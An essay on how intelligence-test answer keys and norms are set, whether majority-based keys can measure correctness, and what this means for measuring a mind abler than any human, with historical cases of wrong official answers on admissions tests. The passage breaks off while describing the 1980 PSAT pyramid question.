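# Measuring intelligence beyond human level when test answers are fixed by human norms

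## How intelligence tests fix their answers and their scores

An intelligence test is a set of problems that an examiner gives to many people under the same conditions to compare how well they reason, remember, and handle words and numbers. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his student Théodore Simon published one of the first in 1905, when schools in France had no reliable way to decide which children needed special teaching. Lewis Terman adapted it at Stanford University in 1916, and the United States Army tested recruits in bulk during the First World War. Around the middle of the century, David Wechsler developed the adult test that psychologists now use most. These tests usually produce one number, the intelligence quotient or IQ, on a scale where 100 is average.

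People write the questions on an intelligence test, decide which answers earn credit, and form the group against which each new test-taker is compared. It is therefore unclear whether such a test could detect a mind that reasons better than all of them. That depends on two parts of the test that are easily confused. The answer key lists the answers scored as correct. The norms are tables that convert the number of correct answers into a standing among other people.

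Pearson (2024), the company that publishes the Wechsler tests, gives an example in a sample score report for the fifth edition of the adult test. The test-taker earned 31 raw points on Similarities, a part in which one explains how two things are alike. Raw points are awarded using only the answer key. The norms for the person's age then convert the 31 points into a scaled score of 14, which is at the 91st percentile, on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average) of 3. When the same answers are scored against the norms for people aged 20 to 34, the Similarities score falls to 13 and the Vocabulary score rises from 15 to 16.

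### Who decides which answer is right

Take a number series from Army Alpha, the written test for American recruits: 3, 6, 8, 16, 18, 36. The rule is to double, then add two, then double again, so the next number is 38. If most recruits had written 72, the answer would still have been 38. This is a veridical key: facts, proof or research findings fix the answer, whatever people reply. (A strict mathematician will object that other rules also fit those six numbers, which is a real difficulty, though not one that a vote would cure.)

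Other questions have no such fact behind them, or none that anyone can look up. For example, how good an idea is it for an employee to suppress his anger when a supervisor gives him negative feedback? *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, an evaluation of a test of skill with emotions, points out that the answer depends on the aim, because suppression may keep the boss friendly but do little for the employee's self-esteem. An expert key scores such questions by the answers of chosen specialists. According to *Measuring Teachers’ Social-Emotional Competence*, this is the most common method for tests that describe a situation and ask how to act, and test-takers earn more points the closer they come to the experts' ratings. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring of the older version of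 their test, in which a person who picks the answer that 81% of the experts picked gets 0.81 of a point. *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* reports that for the Eyes Test, another test of reading emotions, only five of eight judges had to agree on a word before it counted as correct.

A consensus key comes from the answers of a sample of people, usually the same people who supply the norms. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) explains the two main versions with a photograph of a face. In the example, 5% of the sample call the face happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry. Mode scoring gives one point for the most common answer and none for any other, so "sad" earns 1 and "scared" earns 0. Proportion scoring gives each answer a score equal to the share of the sample that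 chose it, so "sad" earns 0.60 and "scared" 0.20. Neither version uses what the person in the photograph felt to score the answers.

Proportion scoring can give a sensible answer a low score because few people chose it. *What Is Going On?*, a study of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, used a cartoon in which somebody is about to drink from a punchbowl with a frog in it. Eighty percent of the healthy comparison group answered "disgust", so that answer scored 80. "Surprise" scored 6, although it is also a reasonable reaction.

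For most reasoning questions in mainstream IQ tests, the test's author fixes the answer by rule or calculation rather than by polling the public. In a matrix problem, the author chooses a rule, such as each figure in the row gaining one side, then draws a grid of figures that follow it and leaves one out for the test-taker to supply. The author also starts from a rule in a number series, and calculates the answer to an arithmetic problem. When Mayer and colleagues moved their own test to a veridical key, they described the method as closer to the practice of established intelligence tests. The complaint that a test merely rewards thinking like the majority therefore applies to consensus keys, which are used mainly in tests of emotional and social skill, and not to the core of IQ tests.

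People chose to count arithmetic as a sign of intelligence, but they did not choose that seven eights make 56. *The Measurement of Intelligence*, a 1920s study by Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, rightly held that every measurement of intelligence rests on human judgments of value, even in arithmetic. It argued that people overlook the judgment in arithmetic because they decided once and for all that right answers are better than wrong ones. The study also left room for the distinction between choosing what to credit and determining what is true. It estimated that probably over half of the tests of its day gave credit for truthfulness, and suggested that the power to predict may be an objective criterion of truth.

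### Where human agreement still enters

Some parts of an IQ test ask for an answer in the test-taker's own words. According to a summary by the textbook publisher Macmillan, the Comprehension section of the Wechsler adult test asks people to explain common proverbs or situations. The Similarities section also takes open answers. Examiners can't mark these answers against a simple list of correct ones, so they use a guide that sorts typical replies into grades. *7 Year Similarities Test Item Scoring*, from the British Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), is a detailed example of such a guide for seven-year-olds.

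| How are they alike? | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow and knee | Both are joints | Both bend | Both have skin over them |
| Ice and steam | Both are water in a different state | Both are states of matter | Both are wet |
| Temperature and length | Both are measured in numbers | Both have amount | Both give numbers |

Most of this is reasonable. "Joints" is a better answer than "skin" because it names something that elbows and knees share with each other but not with most of the body. But the last row is hard to defend by logic alone, and "like a ball and socket" earns two points for the elbow and knee, although both are mainly hinges. The guide records somebody's sense of which remark is more intelligent. It also leaves a line under most questions for replies outside the list, which someone presumably has to judge case by case.

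Thorndike and colleagues had the same problem with sentence completion. They asked high-school graduates to fill two gaps in "God made . . . and . . . let him pass for a man". Shakespeare's words are "him" and "therefore". The graduates also offered the pairs "man" and "always", "Adam" and "then", and "animal" and "wouldn't". Scorers must either give each pair a value or draw a line between full credit and none.

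Test makers also rely on agreement when they decide which questions to keep. They try out more questions than they need and compute each question's item discrimination, which is how strongly success on that question goes with a high score on the rest of the test. Suppose 200 people take a trial version, and the makers split them into a stronger and a weaker hundred by their scores on all the questions except the one being checked. That question discriminates well if 80 of the stronger group and 40 of the weaker group give the keyed answer. If only 30 of the stronger group but 50 of the weaker group give it, the usual causes are an error in the key or a second answer that a careful reader could defend. The makers then correct the question or drop it.

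This check is sensible and catches errors, but it can also remove good questions at the very top of the ability range. Suppose a five-option question contains a subtle trap. Weak reasoners guess, and 20% of them choose the right answer by luck. Strong reasoners follow a plausible argument into the trap, and only 5% answer correctly. The key is correct, but the question's discrimination is negative because weak reasoners do better on it than strong ones, so a test maker who relies on the statistics will discard it. The procedure favours questions that the ablest people in the trial answer correctly, and these are not necessarily the questions that would reveal a still abler mind. It does not make false answers true, but nobody knows how many good questions it has removed. The early testers were open about the principle. Thorndike and colleagues report that many of the tasks in Army Beta, which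 did not rely on reading, came from a pool on which people with a reputation for intelligence did better than people with a reputation for dullness, and that the tasks finally chosen were those that separated the two groups most conveniently.

Modern test makers often replace the simple comparison of strong and weak groups with item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A common version is

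$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1.5, a person one unit above the difficulty has a chance of about 82%, and a person one unit below has about 18%. A larger a makes the climb steeper, so that the question separates people near its own level more sharply.

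The model is useful because it places people and questions on the same scale. Two people who took different questions can be compared if an earlier study has linked the questions. But the model takes the answer key as given, so "right" in the formula only means "agrees with the key". Test makers fit a and b to the answers of whoever took the trial. They also set the zero and unit of θ by convention, commonly using the average and standard deviation of a human sample.

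### From a total to an IQ

Binet wanted a scale as simple as a ruler, and he chose age. *Intelligence Testing* (Crump, 2021) describes how he tested hundreds of children of different ages and used their results as the standard for every later child. A seven-year-old who performed like the average eleven-year-old had a mental age of eleven. Later psychologists divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, which gives this child an IQ of 157.

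The method stops working for adults because average performance stops rising with age. Thorndike and colleagues noted that on one of the best tests of the 1920s, the average 25-year-old had a mental age of about 14. A mental age of 17 was therefore only a number on the scale and no longer matched how a typical 17-year-old performed.

Modern tests use the deviation IQ, which is based on rank rather than units of age. The publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a group whose results set the scale for later test-takers. The sample for the fourth edition of Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* was 2,200 children, 200 in each of 11 age groups, balanced by sex, region, ethnicity and parents' education. A later child's total score is ranked against the sample, and the norms convert that rank to a position on a normal curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. The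 child's IQ is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the curve has the same share of people below it as the child has in the sample. A child who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115.

The bell shape of IQ scores comes from the scoring method and is not a discovery about minds. Army psychologists in the First World War had done something similar when they converted raw totals from 0 to 212 into seven letter grades, assuming that ability among draftees roughly followed a normal curve. Thorndike and colleagues warned that nobody knew how far such assumptions were safe, and that equal differences in score should not be treated as equal differences in ability. The second warning also applies to IQ points. A 15-point gap covers the same distance on a curve based on ranks whether it falls near the average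 or near the top, but it need not reflect the same difference in reasoning.

Norms also become outdated, even when the answer key doesn't change. Through most of the twentieth century, groups who took an older test and were scored against its original norms almost always averaged above 100. This rise in scores is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Publishers therefore test a new sample for each revision, so the same answers can earn a lower IQ under the new norms.

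### The highest possible IQ

If IQ restates a person's rank, the top-ranked person has the highest possible IQ. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and the point on a normal curve with one in 8.2 billion people above it lies about 6.33 standard deviations over the mean. The highest IQ is then 100 + 15 × 6.33, or 195, though another convention for placing the top person moves the result by a point or two. Claims of higher scores often come from a different scale. Raymond Cattell's Culture Fair test uses a standard deviation of 24, so the same person would score 252, and the old ratio of ages had no such limit.

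A program that beat every living person would rank first and score about 195, even if its margin were a hundred times larger.

In practice the limit is much lower, because test makers norm tests on samples rather than on the whole human population. The top scorer among 200 children in an age group has an IQ of about 139, and the top scorer among 2,200 has an IQ of about 150. Scores above that come from a curve fitted to the sample rather than from counting people in it.

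Intelligence tests also have a ceiling effect, meaning they cannot separate people who have all reached the maximum score. On the Wechsler children's test, the highest scaled score for a single part used to be 19, which is three standard deviations above average and reached by about one child in 740. Two children with that score might still differ a good deal in ability. After requests from the National Association for Gifted Children, Pearson issued extended norms for the fifth edition that raise the maximum to 28 for single parts and to 210 for combined scores. These norms help separate children who reached the old maximum without answering every question correctly, but separating those who answered everything correctly would require harder questions.

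On a normal curve, a score of 210 corresponds to about one person in nine trillion, and nine trillion is roughly a thousand times the number of people alive. Such a score may help distinguish between very gifted children, but it cannot be a rank that anyone has observed.

### Three questions about a mind above the human range

Researchers already give human tests to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. The paper's technical argument concerns measurement invariance, which requires that people or programs with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving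 each answer, whichever group they belong to. Test makers check how answers relate to the trait in a defined human population. If that relationship is different in programs, a person and a program with the same total score may not have the same ability.

That is a strong objection to reading a program's IQ of 130 as if it were a person's. It is much weaker against a plain count of correct answers under a veridical key, since 38 continues the army's series by the intended rule whoever gives the answer. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* distinguishes the two less clearly than it could.

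*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims of "human-level" performance depend on which humans took the test, and proposes scales for separate capabilities that use the whole world population as the reference group. Because no one can test everybody, the paper uses a language model to extrapolate from the people who were tested. Such scales would remove much of the effect of who happened to be tested, but they would not by themselves show how far a program is above the best person.

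This leaves three questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether an answer key based on the majority's answers can measure correctness or only agreement. The second is how a wrong official answer affects the score of someone who knows the right one, and the conclusions that others draw from the test. The third is what could replace human norms for a mind that has surpassed every human, since ranking it against humans can only place it first.

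## Whether a majority can make an answer correct

Suppose a publisher writes ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one answer that anyone could prove right, given enough time. On seven questions, 80% of the norming sample choose the right answer. On the other three, which contain a trap, 20% choose the right answer and 60% choose the same wrong one. The publisher ignores the proofs and takes a consensus key from the sample.

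A perfect reasoner and a person who always happens to give the most common answer both take the test. Under mode scoring, the perfect reasoner scores 7, with a point for each of the seven plain questions and nothing for the three traps, while the other person scores 10. Proportion scoring narrows the gap, but the perfect reasoner still scores lower, with 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2 against the other person's 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 7.4.

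| | Veridical key | Mode scoring | Proportion scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 10 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Always gives the commonest answer | 7 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Average member of the sample | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

(The last figure assumes that the remaining people spread themselves evenly over the remaining options.)

Under mode scoring, the perfect reasoner scores below the average member of the sample. If people's answers to different questions were independent, 49% of the sample would outscore him, 24% would score lower, and his deviation IQ would be about 95. Real answers are not independent, because able people tend to do well across questions, so the exact figures would differ.

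His score of 6.2 under proportion scoring equals the number of questions that the average member of the sample gets right, because it adds up the shares of people who chose the correct answers. The score therefore describes the sample rather than him. If a sharper sample took the same test, his score would rise even though his answers hadn't changed.

Mode scoring also penalizes learning. If someone starts by giving the most common answer to every question and then sees through the traps one at a time, her mode score falls from 10 to 9, then 8, then 7.

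### Why nobody can beat the typical answerer

The general result needs only a line of algebra. Write p_j(a) for the share of the sample that gives answer a to question j. Under proportion scoring, a person whose answers are a_1, a_2 and so on gets

$$S = \sum_j p_j(a_j) \le \sum_j \max_a p_j(a)$$

The right-hand side is the score of a person who gives the commonest answer every time, so nobody can do better. The same holds for mode scoring, where that person gets full marks by definition. If r_j is the right answer to question j, a perfect reasoner falls short of the maximum by

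$$L = \sum_j \left( \max_a p_j(a) - p_j(r_j) \right)$$

which in the example is 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2 points. A person abler than the crowd can tie with the most typical answerer by agreeing with the crowd everywhere, or lose points by being right where the crowd is wrong. On the score sheet, the lost points look exactly like mistakes.

Some consensus keys don't have this problem. L is zero when the right answer is the most common one on every question, which can happen even on hard questions if people's wrong answers vary enough. Suppose that only 15% of people continue a difficult number series correctly, but no more than 5% give any one wrong number. Mode scoring then picks the right number. The key goes wrong when many people make the same error, and writers of reasoning questions often deliberately look for a wrong answer that will attract people who don't think the question through.

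Barchard and Russell found that under mode scoring, a small group within the sample usually loses points on any question where its most common answer differs from the large group's. They call this absurd when the small group consists of experts. Scoring each group by its own key would remove the penalty, but it would require assuming that all groups know equally much, which is hardly true when one group is made up of experts.

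Barchard and Russell prefer proportion scoring because it need not lower a small group's average. In one of their examples, half of a group choose the first option, a quarter the second, and an eighth each of the other two. That group averages 0.344 on a key made from its own answers, and 0.375 on a key made from the answers of people who split evenly between the first two options. This is a sound defence against the charge of bias between groups, but it doesn't help the perfect reasoner, who scored 6.2 against 7.4 under proportion scoring. Barchard and Russell also note that the small group must score lower if all its members choose one answer and everyone else chooses another.

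### What agreement can and cannot settle

For some questions, the correct answer would change if everyone in the sample changed their answer. "Nice" once meant foolish in English and now means pleasant. The meaning changed because speakers began using the word differently, not because anyone discovered that earlier speakers had been mistaken. A person who insists on the old sense today is wrong, however clever he is. Similarly, offering the right hand is polite where people treat it as polite. On questions like these, agreement makes an answer correct, so a consensus key is the natural way to score them.

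The argument is harder to make for emotional expression, but it has some merit. A scowl works as a signal because most people who see it take it the same way, so a person who reads it as delight has missed what it signals. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* recounts that Mayer, Salovey and Caruso relied on a biological version of this idea, that all humans share their emotions, when they used majority answers as the key to their test. But agreement among most people about what a woman's face conveys does not make them right about what she was feeling, because she may have been acting or tired.

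Even for word meanings, the majority's authority has limits. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet "elm" does not mean "elm or beech", because speakers defer to people who can tell. The answer key also has to come from the right community. Samples of people in Osaka and Ohio would produce different keys for how to hand over a business card, and each key would be correct where it was collected. A very able outsider could learn both sets of manners and get full marks in each place, but she could not be more correct about Osaka manners than the consensus there.

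For other questions, such as the army's number series, the correct answer would stay the same. Agreement can still be good evidence of what that answer is. When many people judge separately, each is right more often than wrong, and their mistakes don't lean the same way, the majority is very likely to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem states this precisely. Most of what anyone knows about chemistry or ancient history rests on the agreement of other people. When there is no better evidence, a fallible answer key based on agreement can also be better than none. Barchard and Russell list the difficulties with a photographed face: experts on emotion disagree, nobody may have asked the person in the picture what he felt, and if someone did, his account may be inaccurate.

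But a key that rests on evidence must be changed when better evidence, such as a proof or a measurement, contradicts it. This view also gives little support to proportion scoring. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people choose one answer and 200 choose another. Proportion scoring gives the leading answer 0.6 of a point, but it should earn the whole point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. It is almost certainly right if people's errors are independent, but it may be wrong if they share an error.

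A third view is that agreement with the crowd measures only conformity. Its best argument is that the scoring formula contains no reference to any fact. A tester could apply proportion scoring to questions about people's favourite colour and day of the week. The scores would vary, and if some people had mainstream tastes across the board, the scores would even be consistent from one half of the test to the other. No statistic computed from agreement alone can show whether a high scorer knows something or merely resembles other people. This view is plainly right for questions of taste and value, and Barchard and Russell name values, beliefs and interests as the areas where groups may disagree most sharply. But it is not true of every consensus key, because a score for knowing what words mean measures knowledge.

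The question of whether an employee should suppress his anger at a supervisor may need to be split in two. The first part is what he should aim for, and no poll can make an answer to that correct. The second is whether suppressing his anger would serve a given aim. A study could test that, so the majority's opinion is only evidence. The perfect reasoner in the ten-question test lost points because the publisher treated questions of fact as if agreement settled them.

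### The four cards

Psychologists have found real questions that work like the three traps. Peter Wason devised one of the best known in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to check is that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The correct cards to turn are the A and the 7, because any number but 3 behind the A would break the rule, and so would an A behind the 7. Turning the 3 doesn't help, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Typically fewer than 10% of people choose the A and the 7. The usual choices are the A and the 3, or the A alone.

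The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave 214 students a version of the task about travel destinations. Seventeen chose the right pair, and 97 chose the pair corresponding to the A and the 3. A proportion key based on these students' answers would give 0.08 of a point for the right answer and 0.45 for the popular wrong one.

Scholars have long disagreed about what such results mean. *Reason and Rationality* describes one common interpretation, that they have "bleak implications": ordinary people lack the competence to handle many reasoning tasks and fall back on simple shortcuts that lead them astray. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied in 1981 that any experiment could establish this. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (reprinted as Cohen 2012) opens by describing the whole field as caught in "a web of paradox".

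His argument starts with what gives the rules of good reasoning their authority. Someone who proposes a system of logic or probability has to show that it fits the particular inferences people find compelling, much as a grammarian relies on what native speakers find acceptable. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to rely on the same intuitions. Because the description of that ability and the rules for judging it both come from these intuitions, they can't conflict. On his view, when people in an experiment depart from the rules, they have made a slip, lacked some information, or understood the task differently, or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

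History gives this some support. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians considered a coin-tossing game, now called the St Petersburg paradox, in which the average winnings are infinite but no sensible person would pay much to play. They changed the theory rather than conclude that sensible people were foolish.

Cohen's argument is nevertheless poor support for a consensus key, because he appeals to considered intuition, while a test publisher collects first answers. A student who is shown the 7 with an A behind it will agree that the rule is broken, so ordinary intuition about a single card contradicts the common answer. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel noted that people in such experiments are sometimes quick to admit their error once someone points it out.

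A more serious difficulty for Cohen is that people can go on endorsing a bad rule after reflection. Some gamblers will defend at length the belief that black is due after a run of red. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1980 that the considered judgment of experts should set the standard instead. Stanovich and West observed that defenders of ordinary reasoning reject the official rule when most people break it, but never seem to find fault with a rule that most people follow. If they had doubted the rules on their merits, they should have objected to a few that most people follow too.

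### The answer that abler people prefer

Stanovich and West's own proposal, published in 2000, starts from the fact that ordinary people do not all agree. Stanovich (1999) had pointed out that some people give the right answer even on tasks where the most common answer is wrong. Experts therefore always have some laypeople on their side in the dispute, and one can ask who those laypeople are.

Stanovich and West took the idea from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which a character in an invented dialogue says that the better people understand a principle of choice, the more readily they accept it. The experiment in that paper did not support this claim, since people who read arguments for and against a disputed principle did not move towards it. From this idea, Stanovich and West predicted that if a rule is the right one for a problem, people with more general ability should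 follow it more often. In test makers' terms, they used item discrimination to choose between rival answer keys.

They measured ability mainly by the Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), an exam for American university applicants. The 17 students who solved the destinations problem averaged a total SAT score of 1,270, compared with 1,195 for the 97 who gave the popular wrong answer. Across seven reasoning tasks and more than 500 students, a combined score for following the standard rules had a correlation of 0.55 with SAT scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

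Another of their cases is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 121 of 150 students ranked it higher. The other 29 had SAT totals 82 points higher on average.

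Critics reply that the majority may have answered a different question. Next to the longer option, "bank teller" can suggest "bank teller and not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell from 85% to 57%. Ralph Hertwig, one of the critics, pointed to an older experiment in which 82% of eight-year-olds correctly answered whether a group of flowers that included primulas had more flowers or more primulas. University students probably haven't lost a skill they had at eight. Hertwig blames the word "probable", which has several everyday meanings.

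Wording explains part of the error, though 57% is still a majority. Stanovich and West later clarified that they used ability as evidence about whether a law of probability applies to the problem as people ought to read it, not as proof of the law itself, which doesn't depend on such evidence.

Their method favours an answer if the share of people giving it rises with ability. This is more useful evidence than a majority among clever people, because it can favour an answer that only a minority give. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 56% made the Linda error and 82% failed a version of the card problem. An answer key based on that group's majority would have been wrong on Linda, and quite possibly on the cards as well.

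### Whether the argument goes in a circle

Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams immediately objected that this reasoning is circular, because it identifies smart people by their right answers and right answers by whether smart people give them. The objection would succeed if the SAT contained the Linda problem, but it doesn't. Most SAT questions have answers that no one disputes, and Stanovich and West reported similar results with vocabulary and pattern tests. A person's vocabulary score doesn't depend on which answer to the Linda problem is counted as right. The correlation could also have been negative, and on some problems it was.

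A weaker form of the objection still holds. Exams reward people who read a question literally and ignore what the examiner might have meant in conversation, and the same habit helps with the Linda problem. Abler students may therefore prefer the official answer partly because they are better at taking exams. To that extent, their preference would not show that the official answer rests on the best reading of the question.

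It is also uncertain how far ability on one kind of problem carries over to another. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and various tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligent people can still reason badly. Stanovich (2013) reports almost no relation between intelligence and myside bias, the habit of finding more arguments for one's own position than against it, so the preferences of abler people give little guidance there. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, still treated it as an open question whether intelligence and rationality are separate. If they are the same, Goodie and Williams's complaint regains some force, but otherwise being good at one is weaker evidence about the other.

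In the most instructive case, the relationship with ability was reversed. Suppose one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test always detects it but also comes out positive for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have AIDS? In a population of 100,000, all 100 people with the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 of the other 99,900. The chance is 100 in 5,095, or just under 2%.

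Stanovich and West found that students who answered above 90% had higher ability than students who answered below 10%. They took this as a sign that the standard rule might not suit the problem, but that seems wrong, because the problem specifies a random choice from a population with a known rate of disease, and anyone can check the answer by counting. They also mention a better explanation, which is that the phrase "false positive rate" confused people. The pattern partly reversed when they removed it. A publisher who had picked the answer key by its correlation with ability would have picked a false answer to the question as written.

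### A reasoner abler than everyone

If every human, however able, gives the same wrong answer to a question, a consensus key gives no credit to the one reasoner who gets it right. Stanovich and West's method does not help either, because answers cannot correlate with ability to compute when everyone gives the same one. If a few people do differ, the trend from average people to the ablest may be towards the right answer or towards a mistake that able people are more prone to, as in the five-option question that misled strong reasoners more often than weak ones.

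One could add the new reasoner to the sample as its ablest member and give its answers the most weight, but only after establishing that it is abler by using other questions with veridical keys. Its authority on the disputed question then rests on its record elsewhere. A good record is a reason to recheck one's own answer but not to stop examining the question, because in the AIDS problem, too, the people with the better record on other questions were more often wrong.

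The reasoner can also show why its answer is right. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that people did better on Wason's cards when they discussed them in groups. Discussion could help because a person who would never have thought of turning the 7 can follow the reason for turning it within seconds. Finding the answer takes more ability than checking it. Where that is true, a single reasoner can persuade everyone else without asking them to take its superiority on trust. Where a demonstration is too long for any person to follow, or the outcome is too distant to observe, people can judge the reasoner only by its record.

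## Published tests whose official answers were wrong

Test-takers have several times proved a publisher wrong with a short demonstration. The best-documented cases come from American admissions tests of the early 1980s. In one of them, a 17-year-old supported his answer with a model he had built. Some publishers marked a false answer as correct. Others left the right answer out of the options, credited only one of two right answers, or treated a matter of taste or custom as fact.

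### Tastes and customs scored as facts

Binet and Simon's 1908 scale included pairs of drawn faces, and the examiner asked the child which face was prettier. Terman kept the task for five-year-olds in 1916 and gave credit only to a child who chose the intended face in all three pairs. The test's makers based the correct answers on what they themselves found pretty. One face in each pair was plainly meant to be ugly, so the task may still have worked well for checking whether a small child could follow an instruction and compare two things.

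Terman's test still had such an item decades later. In 1980 John Grady, a federal judge in Chicago, reviewed each question on three IQ tests in a lawsuit over the placement of black children in special classes. He found the item with faces in Terman's test biased, and he had doubts about eight questions from Wechsler's tests for children, including one that asked what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. He still ruled for the schools because he thought so few doubtful questions were unlikely to have decided where a child was placed.

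The Army tests of the First World War had similar faults. In Army Beta, recruits drew in whatever was missing from a series of pictures. Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), tells of a Sicilian recruit who added a crucifix to a house that lacked a chimney, because houses where he came from had crucifixes. The examiner marked him wrong. Army Alpha asked whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Crisco is a cooking fat, so the official answer was correct, but it was a mistake to treat ignorance of an American grocery brand as a lack of intelligence.

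Verbal questions on admissions tests raise the same difficulty. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) writes the SAT for the College Board, an association of schools and colleges, and ETS staff review each new version. For *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, the journalist David Owen (1985) obtained the reviews of the May 1982 version, which had been evidence in a court case. One question asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "phoenix" and "immortality", and the options included "sphinx" and "mystery". One reviewer remarked that the phoenix, strictly speaking, symbolizes death and rebirth. Another thought critics might pick on the question, and the editor answered, "Think we can defend", though a defensible answer isn't necessarily the only good one. According to Owen, the reviewers switched between two dictionaries depending on which supported the official answer. Owen was a hostile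 critic, however, and frank notes between colleagues often look bad when published.

In 2003, ETS had to abandon its official answer to a question on the October 2002 PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT that also helps decide who wins National Merit scholarships. Students had to find the error, if any, in a sentence that began "Toni Morrison's genius enables her to create novels", and the official answer was "no error". *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that Kevin Keegan, a Maryland teacher, objected that "her" cannot refer to a possessive such as "Morrison's". ETS replied that the sentence was idiomatic English, and each side found grammar books that supported its position.

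If correctness in a language depends on usage, ETS had the better case, since good writers regularly use such sentences. But some students had learned the stricter rule from widely used textbooks, and about 47% of test-takers lost the point. The College Board dropped the question and raised almost 500,000 scores. Keegan was still dissatisfied, because students who had chosen his answer received no credit.

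### Two right answers, one of them credited

The mathematician and physicist Banesh Hoffmann attacked multiple-choice testing in *The Tyranny of Testing* (1962). He began with a letter to *The Times* of London from a father whose nine-year-old son had to pick the odd one out among cricket, football, billiards and hockey in a school entrance examination. The father chose billiards because it is the only one played indoors. A colleague chose football because players don't strike the ball with an implement, and a neighbour chose cricket because the aim in the other three is to put the ball into a net. The boy chose hockey because he thought it was the only girls' game. Hoffmann first ruled out hockey because it had the weakest case, then noticed that being the only option he could rule out set it apart from the others and might make it the best answer.

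A child earns the mark on such a question by guessing which difference the examiner had in mind, and a cleverer child sees more differences to choose from.

Hoffmann also discussed a sample chemistry question about what burning gasoline in an engine does *not* involve. The official answer was the conversion of matter to energy. That suits an elementary course, but a student who knows Einstein's equation relating mass and energy could object. Burning a litre of gasoline releases about 34 million joules, so the exhaust gases, once cooled, weigh about 0.4 millionths of a gram less than the fuel and oxygen did. The official answer is defensible because no atom disappears, but a student who knows more physics still has more reason to hesitate.

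Testers mainly replied that a single bad question barely changes the total on a long test, and that trials would expose a bad question because the abler candidates would fail to choose the keyed answer. In 1963 ETS published a booklet, *Multiple-Choice Questions: A Close Look*, that showed how strong and weak students had answered its sample questions. Hoffmann doubted that such figures could show an answer to be right. But he offered examples rather than counts, so he could not say how often a deep student lost marks.

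An SAT question from October 1980 is easier to judge, because anyone can check the arithmetic. It asked which of five rows of numbers contains the square of one integer and the cube of a different integer. ETS's answer was the row 3, 8, 6, 9, 7, where 9 is 3² and 8 is 2³. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York State, pointed out that the row 5, 4, 3, 8, 2 also works, because 4 is the square of −2 and 8 is the cube of 2. This is easy to miss because 4 is also the square of 2.

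According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, ETS raised 20,000 of the 87,000 scores in New York State by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships. It also describes an October 1996 question that asked students to compare two quantities. On one reading, there was too little information to compare them, but the answer key assumed another reading. About 45,000 students, or 13% of those who took the test, received an extra raw point.

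### Five faces, not seven

The testers' statistical reply failed on a question in the October 1980 PSAT, which about 830,000 students took. The question showed two pyramids. ABCD has four faces, all equilateral triangles, and EFGHI has a square base and four equilateral triangles the same size as ABCD's. Students had to work out how many exposed faces the resulting solid would have if face ABC were placed on face EFG so that the corners met. The options ran from five to nine.

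ETS's official answer for the number of faces on the solid formed by joining the two pyramids was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reports that he scored 48 out of 50 and was convinced that this answer, which ETS had marked wrong, was right. He had noticed that two of the small pyramid's exposed triangles each lie in the same plane as a neighbouring triangle of the larger one. Each pair forms a single face, so the solid has five faces.

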